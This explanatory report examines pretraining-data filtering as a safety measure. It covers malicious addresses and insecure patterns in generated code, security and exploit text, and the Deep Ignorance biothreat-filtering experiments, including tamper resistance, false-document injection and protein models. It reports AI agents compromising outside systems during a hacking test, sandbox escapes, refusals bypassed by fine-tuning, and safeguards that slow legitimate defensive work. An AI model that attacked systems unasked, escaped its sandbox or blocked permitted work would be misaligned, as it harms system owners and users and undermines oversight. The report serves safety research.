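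Registration dates would help to show whether a model memorised a scam address, even without access to its training corpus, because it can't have memorised an address that nobody had registered when its training data ended. Researchers with access to the corpus could search for each address. If an address is missing, the model must have guessed it or copied it from the request. For the addresses they find, researchers could check whether those in more documents also appear more often in the model's code, and whether this still holds when the request doesn't name the service. The most direct test would be to train the same small model with and without the scam pages. The developers of the models in the audit keep their corpora private, but researchers could search Olmo 3's.

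### Flawed patterns from public code

Insecure code is a more common problem than scam addresses, and it is usually accidental. Public repositories contain old tutorials, student exercises and quick fixes, much of it written with little thought for attackers. A model learns a flawed pattern as readily as a sound one if both are common. Programmers spread such code before language models did. Li and Gao cite research that found insecure snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, in millions of Android apps.

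Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, measured how often this happens in real use. They took 82,843 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT had written code for its users, and searched the code with 648 rules, each describing a known insecure pattern. The results varied widely:

- They report that 14.85% of programs in the languages C and C++ used functions that can write past the end of the memory set aside for them.
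- Of 264 conversations with code for hashing, which turns data into a short fingerprint, 54 broke a rule, mostly by using outdated methods.
- In 30 Java programs that rebuilt stored objects from outside data, none had the checks that would stop an attacker from slipping in harmful data, and ChatGPT never mentioned the risk.
- Of 3,032 conversations with code that generates random numbers, only 17 used a weak generator where security depended on it.

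The first figure appears to come from dividing 581 flagged snippets by 3,911 conversations. As a share of all 7,526 C and C++ snippets, it would be about 8%. The rules match patterns without confirming that the code is vulnerable, and a risky function is safe if the surrounding code checks the length of the data first. The rules also miss errors that don't depend on one of the listed functions, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

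Khanmohammadi's team didn't trace any of these flaws to the training data. The link is clearer for outdated libraries, collections of code that programs load from elsewhere. In the code that Li and Gao examined, between 4.6% and 7.0% of the library versions, depending on the model, had known security holes. GPT-4o mini recommended an old version of a popular library with a serious flaw. A model is unlikely to work out an exact version number by reasoning. The number probably appeared on many pages in its training data, written when that version was current, and the model can repeat it even if the data also includes the public notice of the flaw. Both studies mostly cover models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

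### Cleaning, scanning and checking

Developers could remove scam addresses before training by comparing the links in each document with the lists of scam sites. People can agree much more easily on whether an address belongs to a scammer than on whether a page is toxic. Developers could also delete just the address and keep the rest of the page. Chen and colleagues propose using the addresses from their audit to filter training data.

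A developer who cleans a corpus with these lists can't remove addresses that nobody has reported yet. The 62 new sites were on neither list when the audit began. Later additions to the lists help only the next model. Cleaning also doesn't stop a model from guessing a scam address or finding one through a web search, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the theft.

Flawed code is harder to remove because most of it is otherwise useful. A filter that deleted every C program with a risky function would remove a lot of ordinary code. It might also make the model worse at recognising the flaw in a user's program, much as Maini's models became slightly more compliant with harmful requests when trained only on safe pages.

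Some developers of code models scan their training data for malware. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes running an antivirus program over the source files for an open code model and deleting the files it flagged. Such programs mainly look for pieces of known malicious code. Scanning helps keep working viruses out of a corpus, but it can also remove samples that security researchers have published for study. It does not find insecure code, which isn't malware, and it is unlikely to catch scam documentation, whose sample code is an ordinary web request that differs from an honest one only in its destination and the data it sends.

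Checking addresses after the model has written the code is more promising, and Chen and colleagues consider it necessary. Software extracts each address from the finished program and looks it up before the user sees the code. This works whether the address came from the corpus, a search result or a guess, and the developer can update the list every day without retraining the model. When they wrote the paper, Chen and colleagues knew of no major model that did this. Such a check would have caught every malicious program in their audit, but only because the audit identified those programs with the same kind of lookup. It would miss scam sites that nobody has reported.

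The same approach works for packages and for flawed code. Li and Gao's tool checks whether the packages in a program exist and warns the user if they don't. They also asked GPT-4o mini to confirm each package before rewriting its code, which cut the share of invented packages from 7.5% to 3.6%. A direct lookup is more reliable, since a model can wrongly confirm a package it invented. To catch insecure patterns, developers could check code as the model produces it, using rules like those in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study. The checks would have to run by default, because the users in that study seldom asked about security.

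Such a rule could also have stopped the 2024 theft without a list of scam sites. No legitimate service asks for a private key, so a check for code that sends one over the internet would have flagged the trader's script even on the day the thieves registered their address.

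## Vulnerability and exploit descriptions

Software makers and security researchers publish a lot about software flaws, mostly so that users can fix them. Attackers can use the same text to find flaws to exploit. Language models learn from it along with the rest of the web, and by late 2026 the strongest models could find and exploit flaws that nobody had described. Whether filtering out security text could prevent this depends on how much of the ability comes from that text and how much comes from general programming skill.

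### Zero-days and n-days

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* explains that the name refers to the number of days users have had to prepare. The flaw becomes an n-day once someone has disclosed it and, usually, the maker has released an update, where n is the number of days since disclosure. Some researchers also call this a "one-day".

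When a flaw is disclosed, it normally gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each flaw a number and a short description. The product's maker publishes an advisory on which update to install. Researchers may add a write-up of how they found the flaw, and sometimes proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates it. A CVE entry mostly helps defenders work out which machines need attention, while proof-of-concept code can save an attacker days of work.

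A flaw described on a public web page has usually stopped being a zero-day by the time a model trained on that page is released. The crawl for Olmo 3, for example, ended in 2024, and the model came out in 2025. Some flaws may still be unpatched at release, however, because the maker ignored a private report and the researcher then published the details, or because the maker no longer supports the product and will not fix it. A public bug report can also describe a crash that nobody has recognised as a security flaw, and a filter that looks for security terms would probably miss it.

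Corpora therefore mostly contain n-day knowledge, which stays useful to attackers for as long as someone runs the vulnerable version. Many home routers, hospital devices and factory controllers go years without an update, and some can't be updated at all, so a five-year-old CVE entry may still describe a flaw that attackers can exploit.

The supply of such text is growing quickly. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. That was roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the release of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws. Most of these disclosures come with a fix, but attackers can also learn from them what to try on machines where the fix hasn't been installed.

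### Models trained on security text

The best public evidence on how security text affects a model comes from experiments that added it to the training data rather than filtering it out. In 2025, two companies each continued pretraining Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on a corpus about computer security.

The network company Cisco built the first corpus to train its model Foundation-Sec-8B. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how a crawler started from security websites and collected more than 4 tebibytes of raw data. A list of about 800 security terms picked out the relevant pages but let in many others, so the team trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled documents to select pages more accurately. They also removed repeated paragraphs and personal information, which left 25 gibibytes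 of text, or 5.1 billion tokens. None of the steps described removed text for being dangerous, and the team repeated text about attackers' tactics and procedures so that the model would see more of it.

Kassianik and colleagues did not take their security pages from FineWeb because it had already lost some of the pages they wanted. FineWeb's language filter doesn't classify CVE descriptions as English because they are full of abbreviations, version numbers and fragments of code. When the researchers tried common quality rules on 1,000 of their own documents, the rules removed pages from the CVE catalogue and from MITRE ATT&CK, a public reference work on attackers' methods, so they dropped most of the rules. Ordinary cleaning therefore removes some vulnerability text from general corpora, though nobody intended it as a safety measure.

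The security company Trend Micro made a similar exception in *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), which applied most of the rules used to build C4 but not the one that deletes every page with a curly bracket. C, Java and many other programming languages use curly brackets, so that rule would delete a lot of proof-of-concept code.

PRIMUS has two parts. The first holds 191 million tokens from chosen sources. Just over half of it consists of 559,054 vulnerability entries averaging 175 tokens, or about a paragraph, each. Another third comes from security companies' websites. The rest includes books, news, and notes on malware by analysts at the company that built PRIMUS, who also watch underground forums and run decoy systems that attract attacks. For the second part, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the first and ran it over FineWeb. It picked out 15.3 billion tokens, roughly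 a thousandth of FineWeb, but removing duplicates left only 2.57 billion. Security text is evidently repeated often on the web, and models tend to memorise repeated text.

Yu and colleagues report that training on PRIMUS raised a model's combined score on several security tests by 15.88%. Kassianik and colleagues compared one of the PRIMUS models with their own and with two sizes of the plain Llama model:

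| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Primus-Seed-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on threat intelligence | 62.3% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Matching a flaw to its type | 63.0% | 72.0% | 62.2% | 70.9% |
| CyberMetric, general security questions | 84.8% | 84.8% | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| SecBench, harder security questions | 73.5% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 83.2% |

Foundation-Sec-8B improved by 9 points on one test, a little on another and not at all on the remaining two. The 9-point gain came on the test that most resembles its corpus, where the model reads a CVE description and names the type of weakness. Public databases often print the type next to the description, so the model may have memorized some answers. But a large supply of vulnerability entries wasn't enough by itself to raise the score, since Primus-Seed-8B didn't improve on this test. The bigger Llama model, which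 had no extra security training, beat Foundation-Sec-8B on three of the four tests.

Specialising also slightly lowered Foundation-Sec-8B's score on the general test MMLU, from 61.7% to 59.3%. *RedSage* (2026) describes a later and larger security corpus of about 11.7 billion tokens, with general educational text mixed in to keep the model from forgetting other subjects.

Removing security text would probably have a larger effect than the modest gains these two companies got by adding it. Meta had already trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, including security pages, so the model had partly learned the subject before the new text was added. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references illustrates the asymmetry. In it, recall depends on the logarithm of the amount of text about a topic. Doubling the text raises that term by 0.3, while removing 95% of it lowers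 the term by 1.3, more than four times as much. Security facts may not follow the same curve.

### Knowing about attacks and carrying them out

All four tests in the table measure knowledge that defenders use. A model could score well on them and still be unable to break into a computer system.

Amazon tested both security knowledge and the ability to carry out attacks when it assessed Nova Premier, its most capable model at the time. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) gave the model a collection of public security questions and forty capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player attacks a deliberately flawed system to recover a hidden string. Nova Premier answered more of the questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did not solve a larger share of the exercises. The team concluded that the model's greater knowledge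 had not made it better at attacking systems.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the model was tested with its safeguards on and the scores don't distinguish refusal from inability. Of the six exercises that Krishna and colleagues describe in detail, Nova Premier solved the simplest. In another, a content filter stopped it before it finished. In the other four, it worked out a sound approach but didn't complete it, which the team attributed largely to trained caution.

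The biology results in the same assessment also suggest that knowledge and skill can improve separately. Nova Premier gained only 2 points on the WMDP biology questions but 14 points on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures. If practical skill can grow that much while factual knowledge barely increases, a score on factual questions is a poor guide to what a filter on facts would prevent.

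In a 2024 experiment, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 a set of software tools and tested it on 15 publicly known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when given the CVE description and 7% without it. It could use a flaw that someone pointed out but could seldom find one itself. GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models tested exploited none, even with the description. Because the researchers supplied the description in the prompt, GPT-4 would have had it even if OpenAI had removed every CVE entry from the training data.

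### What models could do by late 2026

Models no longer need the description. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety rules. At that level a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

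| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, attacks on 22 pieces of software, nearly all with unknown flaws | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, long attack exercises solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

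Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. OpenAI thinks memorization may have inflated this score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different published flaw in the same software from n-day text in its training data, and exploited that one instead.

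To reduce the influence of memory, OpenAI built a second version of the test with 20 serious flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra still succeeded far more often than its predecessor. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In separate trials, which experts supervised without giving advice, it broke into a widely used browser and an operating system through flaws it had discovered itself.

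Outside testers were somewhat less impressed. The security laboratory Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while in OpenAI's trials the model could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents, which may explain some of the difference.

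Anthropic reported a similar development earlier in 2026, when it said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Some security experts doubted that this was much of an advance on existing models, and Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. The jump in disclosures that Emberson counted in June makes that view hard to maintain, although his figures don't show which flaws were found by a model.

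The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released by then. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and says it is better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of a closed test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

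### The case for leaving exploit text out

The argument for excluding exploit knowledge from training was already fairly complete in 2023. According to this argument, a classifier could easily recognise descriptions of specific flaws, exploit code, attack tools and detailed accounts of break-ins. The subject is narrow and most users never need it, so excluding it would do little harm to the model's other abilities. Because models need many examples to learn something, a filter that missed some pages would still work. Attackers would then have to train their own model or get hold of the weights and add the missing knowledge, either of which takes money and expertise. Security professionals with a legitimate need could train specialised models.

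The same reasoning covers a model that attacks systems without anyone asking it to, as happened in 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

Critics reply that the filter makes some attacks easier even as it prevents others, because a model trained without text about security will write insecure code. They expect programmers in a hurry to use that code without a security review, and criminals to take over the servers that run it. They argue that a warning from the model that it can't write secure code wouldn't help much, since many users would ignore it.

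Supporters of exclusion answer that writing secure code takes different knowledge from attacking software. A programmer needs to know the common kinds of mistake and how to avoid them, but has little use for methods of getting past an operating system's defences or the details of a particular flaw from three years ago. A model developer could therefore keep the coding guides and remove the rest.

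This answer is reasonable for programmers but less so for defenders. Hospital security staff need to know whether a published flaw affects their machines, and Kassianik and colleagues built their model for people with questions like that. They also complain that the safety restrictions on commercial models hinder security work. A model could look up CVE entries for these users with a search tool instead of learning them in training, and its answers would be more current, since training data is already months old when a model comes out. But an attacker can also search for an entry, or paste it into a request, as Fang's team did. Excluding CVE entries from training data would therefore neither hurt nor protect defenders much. Exploit code and detailed write-ups are a better target for a filter, because they contain more that a capable model couldn't work out from a one-paragraph description.

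Separating them from the rest is also harder than assumed in the 2023 argument. Kassianik and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.924, but it only had to tell security text from other text, and half of its training examples were about security. The PRIMUS classifier did the same job on FineWeb, and fewer than half of the pages with the lowest scores the team considered were relevant. A safety filter would have to separate security pages that help attackers from those that help defenders, and many pages help both.

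### Would the skill survive the filter?

A more serious problem is that models may not need exploit text to learn how to attack software. Vulnerabilities are programming mistakes, and finding them requires reading code closely enough to notice where it does something its author didn't intend. Developers want coding models to be good at this. If models learn to attack software by learning to program, removing exploit text would leave most of that ability intact.

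Some evidence suggests that models' skill at cyber tasks may come more from general ability than from reading about security. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks and that any skill at them probably reflects general improvement. Astra can't have read about the programs in SRE-Bench, which were written privately for the test, or learned about the zero-days it found from CVE entries. The plain Llama model with 70 billion parameters also scored higher on most tests of security knowledge than the smaller one that Cisco had trained on the subject.

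All of these models were trained on security text, however. Astra's training data presumably included thousands of write-ups about other flaws, and it may have learned a general method from them. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in school mathematics, where documents that showed a method for one problem helped a model with others. A model that succeeds on a new flaw can't be recalling a description of that flaw, but it may still be using what it learned from descriptions of others.

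Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained far behind the more capable Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, and a model can practise it on any code. Turning the flaw into a working attack takes skills that programmers rarely use and that are described mostly in security write-ups. Filtering out such write-ups might therefore slow exploitation more than discovery, which would suit defenders, since they mainly need discovery. This is a guess from one comparison, and the gap may simply reflect that Mythos 5 is the stronger model in general and exploitation the harder task.

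Nobody appears to have published a pretraining experiment that removed exploit text and measured the result. The closest work is by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out text on biological threats. Unlearning studies often use WMDP's questions on computer security, but these studies alter a model that has already been trained, and the questions test what it can recall, not whether it can carry out an attack.

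To test this properly, researchers would train several versions of the same model, one on all the data, one without CVE entries, and one without CVE entries, exploit code or write-ups. They would then compare how well each version wrote secure code, found flaws and exploited them, using flaws disclosed after the training data ended. Cost is probably one reason why no such study exists. Small models can hardly exploit anything with or without the text, so researchers would have to train large models several times to learn much from the comparison.

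Developers don't seem to be running this experiment in their products either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the material its filters removed or redacted, and leaves detecting individual harms to future work. The short account of training data in Astra's system card mentions only reducing personal information. Developers have done more to filter text on weapons, which overlaps less with everyday uses.

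### Classifiers and vetted access

Leading developers keep cybersecurity skill in the model and control who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

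OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to monitor for misuse, and it sets stricter limits on what the model will do for accounts it considers risky. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

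These controls can take into account who the user is as well as the subject, which a training filter can't do. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask for the same analysis, and only vetting the users distinguishes them. The controls sometimes interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop defensive research, and even long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

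Vetted access also depends on the developer keeping the weights private. Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B for anyone to download, and an earlier open model, WhiteRabbitNeo, was built to help with offensive security work without refusing. Neither gives an attacker much help. In Kassianik and colleagues' comparison, WhiteRabbitNeo scored about the same as the Llama models it started from. But if the best open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, defenders have less than a year from the release of a model like Mythos to fix the flaws it can find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the company had found with it were still unpatched.

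## Deep Ignorance: an open model trained without biothreat text

Refusal training offers little protection once a model's weights are public, because a little further training removes the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a developer could prevent a model from ever learning a dangerous subject. A model that hasn't learned how to build a weapon is little help to someone who wants to build one, even if it complies with every request.

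The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They chose biological threats because WMDP had already provided a test and a labelled set of papers. They trained several models from scratch that differed only in how the team filtered the data, so they could attribute differences in the results to the filtering. Several AI companies had said they filtered training data for safety, but none had published how much they removed and what difference it made. Such experiments are expensive for anyone outside those companies, and the computing contract for this project's pretraining came to $476,000.

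### A blocklist and a classifier

The filter began with 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as related to biological threats. A language model went through about 15,000 of them and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. It then reviewed the terms and dropped those that weren't relevant by themselves. The team kept a term only if the threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

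Many of the filter's terms are common in ordinary biology. A random sample printed in the paper includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". The filter therefore flags only documents that contain at least two of the terms. On a set of labelled documents, this rule caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related.

The strict version of the filter deletes every flagged document. The lighter version sends flagged documents to ModernBERT, a small model that the team had trained as a classifier on about 198,000 examples. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear on the web in a lecture, a news article or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those three forms. They also added web pages that another model had labelled.

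The team set the classifier's threshold at a probability of about 1%, so a flagged document stays in the training data only if the classifier scores it as almost certainly harmless. With a threshold of 50%, the blocklist and classifier together would have removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. If the classifier's scores are roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist flagged were probably harmless. The team released a model filtered at the 50% threshold but left it out of the main tests, so those tests can't show whether removing 0.94% of the documents would have been enough.

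The models were first trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions. Developers often finish pretraining with a stage like the second one, called annealing.

| Version | First stage, 410 million documents | Final stage, 89 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Blocklist alone, 8.42% removed | Blocklist alone, 9.36% removed |
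| Weak filter | Blocklist alone, 8.42% removed | Blocklist and classifier, 4.96% removed |

Even the "weak" filter deleted about 35 million documents from the first stage. O'Brien and colleagues later said the results made them more worried about filtering too little than too much. Token-level filters, which hide single words and keep the rest of the document, would waste less text.

Building and running the filter added at most 0.83% to the compute used for training. That figure is for the version that used the classifier in both stages; the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% was used to generate examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once, so the percentage should be lower for larger models.

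### Rebuilding the test

The biology part of WMDP is a poor measure of what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. When they gave three larger models the answer choices without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

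This is a serious problem for a study of filtering, because no biology filter can remove a model's skill at spotting likely answers. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full test, only 7 points more than always picking the longest answer. On the 405 guessable questions it scored 73%, and the model with the weak filter still scored 57%. The full test therefore overstates how much the filtered model knew about the subject.

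The team built two replacements. For one, they dropped the 405 guessable questions, which left 868. For the other, they hid the answers from the model and measured how probable it found each one as a continuation of the question:

score = (1/n) × the sum of log p(token | the question and the answer's earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n stops short answers from scoring higher just because they have fewer tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and D" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

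Hiding the options works better than dropping questions, because on the 868 questions that remain, a model that knows nothing relevant could still score several points above the 25% expected from guessing. The published scores imply that the three larger models would have got between 27% and 34% of them right without reading the questions.

### What the filtered models lost

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered datasets included some documents twice to reach that total.

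| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Classifier in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, guessable questions dropped | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| MMLU, 57 school and university subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
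| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% | 51.8% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that is probably test-taking skill. Deep Ignorance also tested whether the filtered models did worse because they were less used to the format. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points, so the gap stayed about the same.

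Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA probably means little, since the paper elsewhere reports 51.9% for the unfiltered model on the same test. The paper's claim that filtering did no net harm covers only subjects outside biology. The team scored high-school and college biology separately and left out virology and medical genetics, because these subjects overlap with the filter's target. A vaccine researcher considering such a model would need to know how much virology it had lost.

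Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got a similar result at Anthropic in the same month. Their filter, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced weapons knowledge while preserving useful abilities.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, while other open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters score between 61% and 72%. A filter has less knowledge to suppress in a model that would have learned little anyway, and a stronger model might learn more from the pages the filter missed.

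### Circuit Breaking and further training

For comparison, the team applied Circuit Breaking, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, to the unfiltered model. Circuit Breaking had resisted tampering best in an earlier comparison of such methods. It works much like the unlearning method that Li's team published with WMDP. On hazardous texts, it turns the model's internal activity at right angles to its original direction, so that the rest of the network can no longer use that activity.

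Before any tampering, Circuit Breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit Breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden. Neither did much damage to general ability.

When the researchers trained the models further on text about biological threats, the model with Circuit Breaking soon scored as high as the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored below the unfiltered model after up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this training as the best methods applied after training. Further training on harmless text also undid Circuit Breaking, while the filtered models' scores on biological threats stayed the same. People often adapt open models to ordinary purposes, so they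 can remove a safeguard like Circuit Breaking without intending to.

Casper, one of the two lead researchers, said in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, because the filtered models did learn some of the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues more carefully claim tamper resistance, meaning that the filtered model still has less biothreat knowledge than the unfiltered one after tampering. They don't claim tamper robustness, because they don't expect a filter to withstand training on an unlimited supply of good data.

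Whether 300 million tokens is a lot depends on whether an attacker is short of computing power or suitable text. It is about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. The team concede that it isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a short fine-tuning job could run a longer one for little extra money. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. Even WMDP's fairly harmless stand-ins were expensive to make, and assembling truly hazardous text should take more expertise. It is still unclear how much of that text an attacker would need, so this part of the argument is only a plausible guess.

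### Text supplied in the prompt

To measure how well a filtered model can use dangerous text in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. The team thinks the small remaining gap may reflect the filtered models' lack of background knowledge.

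The test is easy because the passage supplied always contains the answer. A model with a search tool would also find irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a real project would require it to combine many papers. The result shows that a filtered model can still answer questions from a passage on the subject, but not that it could plan laboratory work from such text.

Models with Circuit Breaking tended to fail the questions even when the abstract contained the answer, because Circuit Breaking disrupts the model's handling of the subject. Filtering and Circuit Breaking together gave the best protection overall, but every combination of defenses failed when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

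O'Brien and colleagues argue that a search tool adds limited danger, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This is true for someone who can understand the papers, but much less so for someone who needs the model to explain them, translate them or point out which ones matter. Developers worry most about this second group when they talk about giving novices "uplift".

### Teaching false facts

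False beliefs might make a model even harder to retrain than ignorance would. Researchers at Anthropic had already had some success in giving a model false beliefs through invented documents. O'Brien's team had Claude rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways. The subtle version replaced technical names and numbers with wrong ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The example Claude received for this version describes the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped, with orange, square colonies. The crude version garbled the text with constant references to school-level cell biology.

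Adding these false documents to the final stage of training didn't work. On multiple-choice questions, the models were slightly slower to learn the missing knowledge in later training. On most other measures, the documents made no difference or raised the score, so models trained on them often appeared more knowledgeable about biological threats than models trained without them.

The team suggest that biology-like text, even when false, made the models better at exploiting patterns in the tests. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced thousands of unrelated errors rather than a consistent false belief. If two papers describe the same bacterium as having different wrong shapes, the model is unlikely to learn either. A set of false documents that agreed with each other might work better, but someone would have to design it. Releasing such a model could also harm doctors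 or students who trusted its confident wrong answers about infectious diseases.

### Facts, attitudes and reconstruction

Filtering worked less well in experiments by Maini's team, where deleting every unsafe page made models slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of those models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The filtered model was only slightly harder to push into harmful behaviour through further training, and some kinds of prompt elicited harmful behaviour from it more effectively than from the unfiltered model.

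Their explanation is that a precise fact comes from a few documents, so a filter can remove its source. But a model can acquire a willingness to insult people or go along with a bad request from almost anything. This fits both sets of results, but Maini's models were small, and the team warn against assuming that large models behave the same way.

Readers raised a different objection when O'Brien summarised the paper on an online forum. One argued that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry, helped by traces in news stories and fiction. Preventing that, the reader said, would mean removing whole sciences from the training data or weakening the model's ability to reason, and either would ruin the model for everyone else. Another reader thought that a model so easily kept ignorant couldn't be very intelligent.

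Small models trained on 550 billion tokens can't show whether a more capable model could work out what a filter removed, since they would struggle to reconstruct anything. The objection that it could has since become stronger, because by late 2026 the best models were finding software flaws that no web page had described. This kind of reasoning may work less well in biology. A program's code contains all the information needed to find its flaws, and a model can read and often run that code, while many facts about a virus come only from experiments. Filtered experimental results might therefore be harder to reconstruct than filtered write-ups of software flaws, but nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

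### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The UK AI Security Institute, which had contributed to *Deep Ignorance*, reported a less encouraging result in October 2026. Its staff and researchers from Oxford and elsewhere studied protein language models, which are trained on amino acid sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen. Most have open weights. According to the institute's summary of the work, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing them.

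*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* trained 23 models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The full corpus had about 50 million protein sequences. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the corpus. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

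They tested the models in three ways:

- The model had to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the ones around them.
- It ranked mutations by their effect, and the team compared the ranking with laboratory measurements.
- From the model's internal activity, the team tried to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

Filtering was selective on all three tests. In the mutation test, the largest unfiltered model's correlation with the measurements on viral proteins was 0.196 higher than the smallest's. For models trained without viral proteins, the gain was only 0.071. On other proteins, the filtered models kept nearly all of the improvement from increasing model size. Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models because a larger unfiltered model learns more from the viral data that the filter would have removed.

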